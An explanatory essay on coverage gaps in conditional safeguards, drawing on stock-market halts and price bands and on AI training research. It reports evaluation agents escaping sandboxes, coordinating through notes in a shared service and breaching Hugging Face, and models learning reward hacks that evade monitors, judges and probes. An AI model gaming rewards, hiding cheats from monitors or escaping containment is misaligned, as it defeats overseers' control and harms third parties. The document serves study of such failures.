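# Coverage gaps in conditional safeguards: how optimizing systems exploit them and how to close them

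## Conditional safeguards and where their protection ends

A conditional safeguard is a protective rule or mechanism that acts only when a stated condition holds. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall by a set amount, websites lock an account after several wrong passwords, and AI companies filter customers' requests to their models. Each of these safeguards does nothing outside certain hours, amounts or settings. These gaps matter most when a person or program pursues a goal that the safeguard obstructs, because that person or program tends to end up operating where the safeguard does not act.

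A conditional safeguard has a harm it guards against, a trigger condition (the test that decides whether it acts) and an action. For example, suppose a shop alarm is set to run from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m. The harm is theft, the trigger condition is that a door opens between those hours, and the action is a siren. A safeguard's coverage is the set of situations in which it acts, which for this alarm is every opening of a door during those hours. A coverage gap is a set of situations in which the harm is possible but the safeguard does not act. The alarm has a gap in the afternoon, when a thief can open a door without setting off the siren. If the windows have no sensors, it has another gap, because a thief can enter through them even at night.

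Let H be the set of situations in which the harm is possible and C the coverage. The gap is H ∖ C, the situations in H that lie outside C. C ∖ H contains the false alarms, such as the owner coming back at midnight for her keys.

Coverage here means where a safeguard acts, and a safeguard can act everywhere and still be weak. Security researchers sometimes use the word to mean strength instead. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against AI agents and graded coverage by how much of an attack a safeguard stops. It found 660 pairings of attack and safeguard. The sources had directly assessed only 278 of them, and the protection was strong in 32 of those.

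### Six kinds of condition

Trigger conditions fall into six kinds, according to what the test looks at.

- Time: new price bands on US stocks, which are limits outside which a stock may not trade, apply overnight from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m.
- Threshold: a circuit breaker halts all US stock trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and a fall of 6.9% halts nothing.
- Counting window: a login page that locks after five wrong passwords in ten minutes stays open to someone who tries four and waits.
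- Length or form of input: a filter that reads the first thousand words of a message passes whatever comes after them.
- Mode or venue: an AI company may run its filters on the public product and leave them off in its own tests.
- Availability of an input: the stall warning on an Airbus A330 needs a valid reading from the sensors that measure the angle of the airflow, and without one it stays silent.

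Real safeguards often combine several of these conditions. The 7% halt applies only before 3:25 p.m., so anyone working out its coverage has to check the time as well as the threshold.

### Some terms from machine learning

Many of the newer conditional safeguards are built around AI models, including large language models. A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more text, including answers and computer code. It is called an agent when developers connect it to tools such as a web browser and let it work through many steps.

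Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model tries actions, a scoring rule turns the results into a number called the reward, and the training process makes high-scoring actions more likely. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the example of a cleaning robot that earns a positive reward for putting a mug in the sink and a negative one for breaking it. If the reward instead measures visible clutter, the robot can score well by hiding things under tables. Earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. It requires only an optimizer, which is any person, program or training process that keeps whatever scores best on its goal. Reward hacking does not require deception or an intent to evade evaluation, according to *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026).

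In refusal training, developers teach a language model to decline certain requests, for instance by rewarding it for refusing to help with a cyberattack. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs or outputs into allowed and disallowed. Fortune (2025) compared classifiers to extra security gates that stop unsafe prompts before they reach the main model. A monitor is a program or model that examines behaviour and flags violations, often by reading the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out an answer. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do what its developers trained it to refuse.

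Refusal training has a trigger condition that nobody writes down. The model refuses requests that resemble its training examples closely enough, and developers find out where the resemblance ends by trying inputs. Written instructions to an agent also have an unstated condition, because they steer the model only while they remain in its context, the text it can take into account at once. One participant in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software-engineering agents, recalled an agent that spawned several thousand sub-agents. The instructions worked as a safeguard only until the sub-agents' contexts overflowed, a condition nobody had chosen. The instructions then dropped out, and the sub-agents deleted the user's home directory.

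### Gap, malfunction and break-in

Suppose a thief empties a shop and the alarm stays silent. If this happened at two in the afternoon, the cause is a gap, because the owner never meant the alarm to act then. If it happened at two in the morning and the battery was flat, the cause is a malfunction, because the alarm should have acted. If the thief cut the siren's wire first, it is a break-in, because someone disabled the safeguard. The right fix depends on the cause. A new battery would not close the afternoon gap, and a monthly test of the siren would not detect it.

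Auditors use nearly the same division. Under PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a company's controls over its financial reporting, a deficiency in design exists when a necessary control is missing, or when a control would miss its objective even if it operated as designed. A deficiency in operation exists when a well-designed control does not operate as designed, or when the person performing it lacks the necessary authority or competence. The standard also warns that people can get around controls through collusion or management override, which corresponds to the cut wire.

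Road vehicles also have separate standards for different kinds of hazard. ISO 26262 covers malfunctioning electronics. According to BSI, the British standards body, it is based on the assumption that a system working normally is acceptably safe. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) drops that assumption and covers hazards that arise when the specification or performance of a working system is insufficient. It excludes faults, which ISO 26262 covers, and cybersecurity threats.

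ISO 21448 is an imperfect fit in two ways. First, it groups insufficient performance with insufficient specification, which are separate here. In the terms used here, a classifier that checks a harmful request and wrongly passes it has malfunctioned, because the request was within its coverage. Second, the standard covers foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use. That scope suits a car on an unusual road better than a safeguard that someone is actively trying to get past.

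Real failures mix the types, and the incident between OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, involved all of them. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access, but they escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers.

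The clearest gap was between public deployment and internal evaluation. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had not extended the safeguards it uses for its public models to all internal evaluations. In this evaluation, its safety classifiers were off and its chain-of-thought monitors did not run. These safeguards had not malfunctioned or been disabled without the company's knowledge. The sandbox, by contrast, was a safeguard that OpenAI had tested and expected to hold, but the agents broke out by chaining together previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages.

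Artifactory had a gap too. OpenAI meant the agents in these runs to work in isolation, but the isolation did not cover files left in this shared service. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces the first contact between agents to May, when an agent that lacked a file left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. They could read and write the notes with the shared credentials OpenAI had given them, without exploiting a vulnerability.

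A warning on 27 June is harder to classify. A security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to agents using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. The safeguard worked if it consisted only of the alert, but it failed in operation if it also included the people who could stop a run. The auditors' definition favours the second reading because it includes the person performing the control. Wider monitoring would not have changed the decision, since the existing monitoring had already detected the activity.

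### Why designers add conditions

Designers add conditions to a safeguard to stop it from acting when it isn't needed. An alarm that rang every time any door opened would leave few gaps, but people would switch it off. When a designer narrows C, the false alarms (C ∖ H) stay the same or shrink, but the gap (H ∖ C) stays the same or grows. Only a condition that matched the harm exactly would avoid this tradeoff. Designers rarely have one, so they use a measurable stand-in for the harm, such as the time or the size of a price move.

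The A330's stall warning depends on a sensible condition that can silence it during a stall. A stall is a loss of lift that occurs when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. The sensors that measure this angle need enough airflow to give a valid reading, so when all three airspeed measurements are below 60 knots, the aircraft's computers treat the angle readings as invalid and the warning stops. One purpose of this rule was to prevent spurious warnings. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was in a stall over the Atlantic when its recorded speeds became invalid, and the warning stopped as designed even though the aircraft was still stalled.

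A more ordinary reason to make safeguards conditional is that they take computing power and staff time and slow work down. Participants in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* reported that teams sometimes resisted safeguards that might constrain performance, even when they recognized the risk; one said that "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed". When OpenAI (2026) announced stricter controls on its infrastructure after the incident, it said that they slowed its research. A condition lets an organization accept these burdens only where it expects trouble, which is reasonable if the expectation is right.

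A market safeguard can itself do damage, because a price band that blocks mistaken orders also blocks correct responses to bad news. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reported that major US exchanges are extending trading into the night from late on Sunday, 6 December 2026. The new overnight bands that accompany this change end at 4 a.m. *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), in which the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, approved the bands, gives the exchanges' reasons for that end time. Companies often publish earnings and other important news before the main session opens, and the exchanges wanted prices to absorb that news without limits based on the previous day's trading. The end time therefore reflects a judgement about when large price moves are likely to be justified,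 and it leaves an erroneous order at 5 a.m. outside the overnight bands.

To measure how dangerous a model could be, a developer has to see what it does when nothing holds it back, a need that arises only in testing. OpenAI ran ExploitGym without its production classifiers, on models whose tendency to refuse cyber requests it had reduced, to estimate their maximal capability. Measuring capability is a good reason to switch off a classifier that would block the activity being tested. It is a much weaker reason to leave out a monitor that only reads and raises alerts, since such a monitor need not change the score unless the model behaves differently when it expects an observer. A single decision to run "without safeguards" can remove both.

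### A gap is an exposure

Finding a gap shows that harm could pass through it unchecked, but showing that anyone has used it takes further evidence. Truong-Le and colleagues make a similar distinction in their review, recording whether researchers had seen an attack in the wild, demonstrated it in a sandbox or only described it in theory. They also caution that how often an attack appears in the literature does not measure how often it happens.

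The PCAOB tells auditors that they must test a control directly, because they cannot infer that it is effective from the absence of detected errors. This applies even more to a coverage gap, where the safeguard produces no record. A shop alarm that runs only at night will log no daytime thefts, however many occur.

The July incident is fair evidence that the gap in monitoring let the harm through. OpenAI reviewed the evidence and concluded that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate probably overstates how well its July monitors would have done, because OpenAI had by then used what it learned from the incident to make its monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour. The incident is not evidence that the agents were in the unmonitored evaluation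 because the monitors were off, since OpenAI had put them there. Showing that would require giving the same agents a choice between monitored and unmonitored routes and finding that they shifted towards the unmonitored ones.

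## Judging whether a gap will be exploited

An optimizer will exploit a gap if it finds it and exploiting it has a higher payoff than the alternatives. A simple payoff model can estimate the incentive, and elementary probability can give rough odds of discovery. Neither needs much data, so a designer can use them to judge a safeguard before anyone has tried to get around it.

### A payoff model

Suppose an optimizer has three options. It can do honest work, which yields v. It can commit the violation where the safeguard acts, which gains g but is detected with probability p and penalized by L, so it yields g − pL on average. Or it can move to the gap, which reduces its gain by k, and commit the violation there undetected, which yields g − k. For a thief facing an alarm that runs only at night, k is the extra trouble of stealing in the afternoon.

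The optimizer uses the gap when g − k exceeds both alternatives:

g − k > v and g − k > g − pL

In other words, k must be smaller than both g − v, the advantage of the violation over honest work, and pL, the expected penalty. The following example starts with g = 10, v = 6, p = 0.9, L = 20 and k = 1, and changes the safeguard in two ways.

| Safeguard | Honest work | Violation where covered | Violation in the gap | Pays best |
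|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap open, L = 20 | 6 | 10 − 0.9 × 20 = −8 | 10 − 1 = 9 | The gap |
| Gap open, L = 200 | 6 | 10 − 0.9 × 200 = −170 | 10 − 1 = 9 | The gap |
| Unpredictable 70% detection everywhere, L = 20 | 6 | 10 − 0.7 × 20 = −4 | No gap left | Honest work |

Raising the penalty L tenfold changes nothing, because L does not appear in g − k. Checking everywhere makes honest work the best option, even though each check is less reliable than before.

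A penalty can cause an optimizer to move to the gap. With L = 0, it would commit the violation in the covered region, which yields 10, because reaching the gap reduces the payoff by 1. Once L rises above about 1.1, the gap yields more. The violation then continues where the safeguard doesn't record it, and no value of L makes honest work the best option. To achieve that, the designer would have to raise k above 4 or make honest work yield more than 9. An attacker with no honest use for the system has v = 0, so only a high enough k can deter them from using the gap.

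Random checking can fail too. In this example it deters only if pL exceeds g − v, which means detecting more than 20% of violations. Below that rate, violating is better than honest work even though nobody can predict the checks. Even at 70% detection, a violation worth more than 20 beats honest work. L also has to be a penalty that affects the violator. Someone who can open a new account for free after a ban faces an L close to zero. And if a single success does irreparable harm, 70% detection after the fact is inadequate because the check neither prevents nor undoes the harm.

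False alarms weaken random checking further because they reduce the expected reward for honest work. If the check wrongly flags honest work with probability f, the expected reward for honest work is v − fL, which exceeds the reward for the violation only if (p − f)L is greater than g − v. With 70% detection and 50% false alarms, honest work and the violation both have an expected reward of −4. If a check flags honest work as often as violations, it has no deterrent effect, however large the penalty.

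Training tends towards the option with the highest reward over many rounds, even if the optimizer never does these calculations. People are less predictable because they may misjudge p or have scruples that the model leaves out. Designers will rarely know the exact values, but they can still use the model to check which quantity a proposed fix would change and whether that quantity affects the choice.

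### How optimizers find gaps

An optimizer can find a gap by blind trial, by reasoning about the rules or by querying the safeguard repeatedly.

Reinforcement learning finds gaps by trial and error, even when the model has no information that a safeguard exists. A few of the model's answers happen to fall where the safeguard does not act. Those answers keep their full reward, so the next batch contains more like them.

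If a single answer falls in the gap with probability q, the chance that at least one of n answers does so is 1 − (1 − q)^n. In training, n is large. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a model on 256 answers per step, 16 for each of 16 problems. With q = 0.001, the chance that at least one answer falls in the gap passes 50% within the first three steps and reaches about 98% after 16 steps, or 4,096 answers. Their full runs of 400 steps produced 102,400 answers, which gives a one-in-100,000 behaviour a 64% chance of appearing at least once.

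The formula assumes that the tries are independent, that q stays the same, and that q is not practically zero. The last assumption sometimes fails. *MONA*, an update on experiments with a training method of that name, describes an early version of a coding task in which the starting model had very little tendency to cheat, and ordinary reinforcement learning produced safe behaviour without special protection. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI reports building about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and finding it harder than expected to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning. The group suspects that the Qwen 3 models it used tend not to carry a habit of cheating from one problem to the next. It found that another family, GPT-OSS, did so much more readily, so the same gap can be safe with one model and not with another.

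An optimizer that can reason about the rules may need no trials. A trader who reads that the new overnight price bands end at 4 a.m. knows when their coverage stops without placing an order. Language models can make the same kind of inference. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers read a frontier reasoning model's chain of thought and commonly found coherent plans to subvert its task. They caution that a chain of thought may omit some of the model's reasoning, so the model may make such plans more often than it writes them down. A low q under blind trial is therefore little reassurance when an optimizer can find the gap by reasoning. The agents in the July incident, for example, went to Hugging Face because they were looking for the answers.

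Outsiders who cannot read the rules can send inputs and watch which ones get through. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of language-model evaluation and safety, notes that the success of jailbreaks depends on the attempt budget, the number of tries the attacker gets. By the same formula, with q = 0.001, the chance that at least one try succeeds is about 10% for 100 tries and 63% for 1,000. A claim that a safeguard resisted attack therefore means little unless it includes the number of attempts.

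Attackers who learn from each response do better than the formula suggests. Someone looking for a numerical limit between 1 and 1,000 can find it in ten queries by halving the remaining range each time. Attackers who keep trying nearly the same thing do worse than the formula suggests, because if one attempt fails, the others probably will too.

### A monitor that detects one kind of cheating

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a training penalty covers only some forms of cheating. They trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. The model wrote code containing its solution and more code to test it, and earned full reward if the solution passed.

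The model supplied the test, so it could cheat by replacing the test with one that passes anything, deleting the check that each number appears once, or swapping in an easier puzzle. The monitor flagged every replaced test and none of the other cheats. The penalty was a conditional safeguard triggered by the monitor's flag, so the other cheats fell in its coverage gap.

Without a penalty, the model learned to replace the test in most of its answers. With a penalty, it stopped replacing the test and instead deleted the number check in about 26% of its answers, up from 1.6% at the start of this training. The size of the penalty made no qualitative difference, just as raising L from 20 to 200 made none in the payoff model.

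A developer relying on the monitor would have seen a model that never cheated. Ward and colleagues also simulated a developer who used only the reward and the monitor's flags to choose between the standard methods. This simulated developer chose a penalized model that cheated in 28% of its answers.

In a smaller example with payoffs that are easier to follow, SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, answered simple questions about objects. On questions about colour, a faulty reward gave 0.1 extra for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor flagged all of them except "indeed".

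| Answer to "What color is a banana?" | Reward for the task | Extra for the word | Total before any penalty | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | No |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | Yes |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | No |
| A banana is actually green. | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |

Without a penalty, the model often used both "indeed" and "actually". Ward and colleagues then set a penalty of 10 for flagged answers, which brought "actually yellow" down to −8.9 and left "indeed yellow" at 1.1. The model learned to say "indeed" consistently. Its advantage over the plain answer was only 0.1, but adding the word had no downside. Across six small settings of this kind, penalizing flagged answers and discarding them both left models that still cheated, almost entirely in ways the monitor could not detect.

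Ward and colleagues' proposed remedy uses the monitor without changing the reward. They added two groups of parameters to the model, one for behaviour they wanted to keep and one for behaviour they wanted to remove. Answers the monitor flagged could change only the removable group, while unflagged answers changed both. They also trained the model, with the removable group switched off, on ordinary coding problems that offered no way to cheat. After training, they deleted the removable group.

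Under the payoff model, this might work because a flagged cheat still earns its full reward during training, so L is zero and reaching the gap isn't worth even a small k. In the Countdown experiment, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of answers before the deletion and cheated in almost none afterwards, so undetected cheats never became common. On a version of the puzzle that allowed no cheating, its success rate was about 16 percentage points above the starting model's. The routing mattered, because a model that had the same parameters added and deleted without routing still cheated in about 22% of answers.

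Results were more mixed in the six small settings. The method left less cheating than any other method Ward and colleagues tested, but they also penalized flagged answers in a minority of the training samples. It often reduced performance on the real task somewhat. When they swapped the detectable and undetectable words in one setting, the resulting model cheated about 60% of the time. The method depends on detected and undetected cheats being similar enough that deleting the detected ones also removes the undetected ones.

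The researchers tried a version of it on a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which learned from recorded coding sessions instead of by trial and error. Half of these sessions contained cheating, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the trained model never did, while a model trained on perfectly cleaned data cheated on about 30% of them. Without that prompt, most methods produced little cheating, so the comparison was less clear. Each method also had only one training run.

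### Random errors and patterned errors

The monitor in the Countdown experiment missed certain cheats by design. Wong and colleagues' monitors were meant to detect cheating in general but sometimes made mistakes. Such a mistake is a malfunction rather than a gap, but if a monitor keeps making it on the same kind of answer, an optimizer can exploit it as it would a gap.

They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems. The prompt named the function that ran the tests, and the model could replace it by defining its own function with the same name. Passing the tests earned a reward of 3.0, code that compiled earned 0.5, and an answer that the monitor flagged lost 3.0. They ran each experiment ten times with different random seeds, which changed the order of the training data.

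One realistic monitor was a judge, a much larger language model that scored each answer for signs of cheating. The other was a probe, a small classifier that read the model's internal activity. On sample answers collected beforehand, the judge was right 86% of the time and the probe 76%. For comparison, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50% by randomly flipping some of the true labels, which left no pattern in the errors for the model to learn.

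Most runs with the realistic monitors still ended in cheating. The simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy prevented cheating and preserved performance as well as or better than realistic monitors of equal or higher accuracy. A monitor's accuracy before training mattered less than whether its errors formed a pattern.

The expected rewards explain the result for the 90% monitor. A successful cheat earned 3.5 and lost 3.0 nine times in ten, for an average of 0.8. An honest attempt earned 0.5 for compiling and 3.0 about 35% of the time, and it lost 3.0 to a false alarm one time in ten:

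0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25

Honest attempts therefore had a higher expected reward, and the model could not make cheating more likely to succeed by changing how it cheated. At 70% accuracy, the same calculation gives an expected reward of 1.4 for cheating and 0.65 for honest work. The two are equal at an accuracy of about 82%. A monitor whose errors are random therefore still needs to be accurate, and in the simulations more accurate monitors allowed less cheating.

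With the realistic monitors, the model learned to improve its odds by surrounding its cheats with material that made them look legitimate. In the three runs that Wong and colleagues examined, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. When they showed the same answers to three other judges that had not been used in training, those judges' accuracy fell by 30% to 34%. Adding a second judge may therefore close less of the gap than one would expect from its accuracy alone, because the same answers can fool both judges.

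Training against the probe went through two stages. The model first settled on cheats that the probe already missed, and later its internal activity shifted so that the probe missed more. In one run, this shift happened without any cheating. The probe was so sensitive that it falsely flagged about 60% of answers early on, and training gradually reduced the flags. The share of known cheats that the probe detected fell from 89% before the run to 48% after it.

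Wong and colleagues also varied the strength of the intervention. Light or infrequent penalties did not stop the cheating at all. Heavier ones suppressed it better, but in the most forceful configuration, 40% of runs collapsed into answers that made no real attempt at the problem. The payoff model can account for this if it includes doing nothing as an option. When false alarms are common and penalties are large, an empty answer that triggers no flag can have a higher payoff than honest work.

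A safer change was to make honest work succeed more often. On the standard problem set, where the model initially solved about 20% of problems, every unmonitored run ended in cheating. That share fell to 60% on an easier set, where the model initially solved 49%. Training twice as long on the easier set made little difference, so the easier problems had not merely delayed the cheating. Easier problems raise v, which the payoff model predicts should reduce cheating, but they don't remove the loophole.

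Even perfect labels left a gap when they defined cheating too narrowly. In one experiment, the researchers discarded every answer that replaced the tests without solving the problem, yet cheating still emerged in four of ten runs. Training still included answers that replaced the tests but also contained a correct solution, as well as failed attempts to replace the tests, so the model kept practising this behaviour.

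### Closing gaps one at a time

If a designer closes a gap without making honest work more attractive, the optimizer still has an incentive to find another. A hide-and-seek experiment shows how long this can go on. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents in a space with walls, boxes and ramps. Hiders earned rewards for staying out of sight, and seekers for keeping them in view. Agents could move objects and lock them in place, but earned no direct reward for doing so.

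The space originally had no edge, and Dharna and colleagues recount that the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The designers added boundaries and a penalty for going too far outside them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and after 10 million more, the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the space and lock them there.

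Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage. But by 380 million games the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box and ride the box to the shelter. They could do this because the simulator let agents move themselves even when they weren't standing on the ground, and the box moved with them. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their shelter. They also found that they could push a ramp into a corner at the right angle and send it through the wall, out of the play area.

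The simulator had allowed agents to ride boxes from the beginning. Seekers had little need to do so while ramps were freely available, and after the hiders began locking the ramps away, the seekers took more than 200 million further games to learn to ride boxes. Someone who had tested the environment for 300 million games would not have seen it happen. A long record without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a gap will remain unexploited, especially if an easier route was available for most of that time.

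Dharna and colleagues describe a similar case with agents trained to fight battles in the computer game StarCraft II. The designers rewarded damage to enemy units, including damage to shields that recharged. The agents learned to let the shields recharge and damage them again instead of finishing the fight. After the designers fixed that, the agents left the area in which the training software controlled them. Control then passed to the game's own computer player, which was good enough to win for them.

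Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, claimed that this pattern is general and named it "nearest unblocked strategy". Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of the subject, describes an AI whose criterion ranks some behaviour X as best. If the designers add a penalty meant to exclude X, the behaviour that now ranks best may well be the one most similar to X that does not trigger the penalty. In the entry's example, programmers give an AI the goal of human happiness and then find it planning to give people heroin. When they penalize heroin, it turns to cocaine, and when they penalize every known drug, it starts to design a new one. Each penalty works until the AI becomes capable enough to think of further options.

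The claim holds only under three conditions. The system must be searching for ways to meet a criterion, so that whatever made X attractive also makes its neighbours attractive. There must be too many options for anyone to list every neighbour of X. And the designers must be unable to specify exactly what they want. The second condition does not hold in noughts and crosses, because a designer can check every square and confirm that none works as a substitute for the centre. Nor does it hold for some real safeguards. A designer can easily list every hour of the day, for example, but not every way of phrasing a request.

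For the payoff model, the claim implies that k will usually be small. If many behaviours serve nearly as well as the one the safeguard blocks, a system loses little by switching to one of them. In the Countdown experiment, the cheat that replaced the penalized one also involved editing the test, and it was the most common of the remaining cheats in the starting model. This suggests that for a training process, the "nearest" strategy is the one the model already tries most often. Designers can measure how often the model tries each strategy before training begins.

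In a discussion below the Arbital entry, a commenter named Paul agrees with most of the reasoning but doubts its importance. He thinks people are unlikely to build systems that maximize a goal minus an improvised list of penalties, because such designs look doomed for many reasons. On that view, the argument counts only against one bad way of building AI. Paul may be right that the design is poor, but researchers do try it. Wong and colleagues describe detecting and penalizing as the simplest approach to reward hacking, and it is the baseline in both their experiments and Ward's.

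Arbital concludes that a system should choose from categories its designers have approved, rather than from everything they have not forbidden. If the approved categories are vague, this only moves the problem. But a list of permissions still blocks behaviour nobody thought of, which a list of prohibitions would allow.

### Objections from scale and design

The machine-learning evidence comes mostly from small models, and Ward and colleagues built the blind spots into their monitors themselves. They acknowledge that they chose settings in which penalties lead to undetected cheating and did not measure how often that happens in practice. Their reinforcement-learning monitors were simple rules, and before the main training they gave the 8-billion-parameter model examples that made its early cheating more consistent. The 26% figure comes from one puzzle and one monitor, so it can't be assumed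 to hold for other systems.

The objection applies less to Wong and colleagues, whose model found the weaknesses in the judge and the probe through ordinary training. They did not build in those weaknesses, or prompt or prepare the model to cheat. But they too used a single small model, trained it to answer without a chain of thought, and gave it tasks with a known loophole, whereas real training covers many tasks whose loopholes nobody has listed.

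It is also hard to tell how far the errors of monitors in real use follow a pattern. When METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, released *MALT* (2025), a set of 10,919 labelled agent transcripts, it explained that researchers lacked such public data for realistic tasks, which limited how they could measure a monitor's accuracy. Researchers can use this data to find behaviours a monitor misses today, but not to determine what a model would learn to do after thousands of steps of training against that monitor, since the accuracy of Wong's judges before training did not predict how well they held up.

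Larger models could make coverage gaps more or less of a problem. In Wong's experiments, more capable judges lost less accuracy during training, so better monitors may leave smaller gaps. But a more capable optimizer is also better at working out the rules, and the model whose plans appear in *CoT Monitoring* was a frontier system. The argument that gaps will matter less at scale depends on monitors improving faster than the models they watch, and none of these experiments tests that.

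The incentive to exploit a gap does not depend on the system's size. If exploiting the gap brings more reward than honest work, it does so for an 8-billion-parameter model, a frontier agent or a human trader, though their chances of finding it differ. EleutherAI's difficulties are a good reason not to assume that a gap will be found. Still, a designer who expects thousands of attempts, or an opponent who can read the rules, has little reason to expect a gap to stay unused if it is easy to exploit and brings a large reward.

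## Mapping coverage by time and price: stock-market halts

A designer has to find a gap before judging whether anyone will use it. When a safeguard depends on the time or on a price, finding its gaps is mostly a matter of listing the times and prices it covers. US stocks are a good place to practise because their safeguards change several times a day and the trading day has just grown longer. The Associated Press reported in *Wall Street was up all night as 1st day of 23-hour trading* (2026) that overnight trading began as planned on 6 December 2026. Major US exchanges now trade 23 hours a day from Sunday evening to Friday evening.

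A coverage table for the clock has one row for each stretch of time in which the rules stay the same and one column for each safeguard. The first step is to name the harm, which here is a trade at a price far from what the stock is worth, whether the cause is a mistyped order, a panic or a manipulator. The next is to list every time at which a safeguard starts, stops or changes strength, and to begin a new row at each. Each cell records what the rules say about that safeguard during that period and what the safeguard needs in order to act. Finally, the rows must add up to 24 hours, because people who list safeguards usually write down the hours each one covers and miss any hour that none of them covers.

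### Halts for the whole market

Nasdaq's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Frequently Asked Questions* lists two levels beyond the 7% halt. A 13% fall in the S&P 500 from its previous close has the same effect as a 7% fall, with the same cut-off at 3:25 p.m. Eastern Time. A 20% fall at any time in the main session ends trading for the day. If the index closed at 6,000 yesterday, the three levels today are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800.

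From 3:25 p.m. the first two levels no longer halt trading, so the index can fall 19% in the last 35 minutes without interruption. Each of these levels can also trigger only once a day. If the index falls 7%, recovers after the halt and falls 7% again, trading continues unless the loss reaches 13%. Falls are measured from the previous day's close, so the index can fall 6.9% on two consecutive days, 13.3% in total, without a halt.

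The breakers act only in regular hours, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. They measure declines from the previous close, so an overnight slide that left the index 8% lower at the open would trigger a halt soon after 9:30, too late to interrupt panic selling at 2 a.m.

### Price bands for single stocks

A second safeguard, called limit up-limit down, works on one stock at a time. Exchanges designed it after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when many share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Its price bands lie a set percentage above and below a reference price, which in regular hours is the average price of trades over the past five minutes.

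For stocks above $3, the bands are 5% above and below the reference price for Tier 1, which includes the companies in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, and 10% for most other stocks. A Tier 1 stock with a reference price of $25 can normally trade between $23.75 and $26.25. Stocks at $3 or less have wider bands. In the last 25 minutes of the day, the percentages double for Tier 1 stocks and for Tier 2 stocks at $3 or less.

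If the best offer to sell falls to the lower band, or the best bid rises to the upper one, the stock enters a "limit state". Traders then have 15 seconds to fill or cancel the orders at the band. If they don't, the listing exchange must pause trading for five minutes and then try to reopen it with an auction. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses in 2025, so about one limit state in nine led to a pause.

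Since the reference price follows the market, these bands limit how fast a stock moves but not how far. A stock that drops 4% every five minutes and holds steady in between never touches a 5% band, but it loses 39% of its value in an hour. The exchanges chose this design deliberately because they wanted to stop sudden jumps while letting prices respond to real news.

### What the overnight bands cover

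Until December 2026, limit up-limit down applied only in regular hours. The overnight bands, which the SEC approved in August as Amendment 27 to the plan, took effect when overnight trading began, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Exchanges Launch 23-Hour Trading, Five Days a Week* (2026). They are wider than the daytime bands and stay fixed all night.

The exchanges explain the calculation in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). It uses two reference prices, the official close and the last sale of a round lot (usually 100 shares) as of 7:45 p.m. A single price could be out of date by 9 p.m. if a company published its results after the close. The lower band is 20% below the lower reference price, and the upper band is 20% above the higher one. The minimum distance is $3 for stocks that closed at $1 or more and $1 for cheaper ones, which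 keeps low-priced stocks from having bands only a few cents wide.

| Close | Last sale by 7:45 p.m. | Lower band | Upper band |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50 | $40 | $60 |
| $50 | $40 | $32 | $60 |
| $5 | $5 | $2 | $8 |
| $2 | $2 | None | $5 |

The "20% band" is therefore 20% only for some stocks. Below $15, the $3 minimum is wider than 20%, so a $5 stock can lose 60% overnight. At $3 or less, the lower band is zero or below, so there is no lower limit. By the LULD Operating Committee's counts, roughly 1,250 stocks, excluding exchange-traded products, were in about that price range on an average day in 2025.

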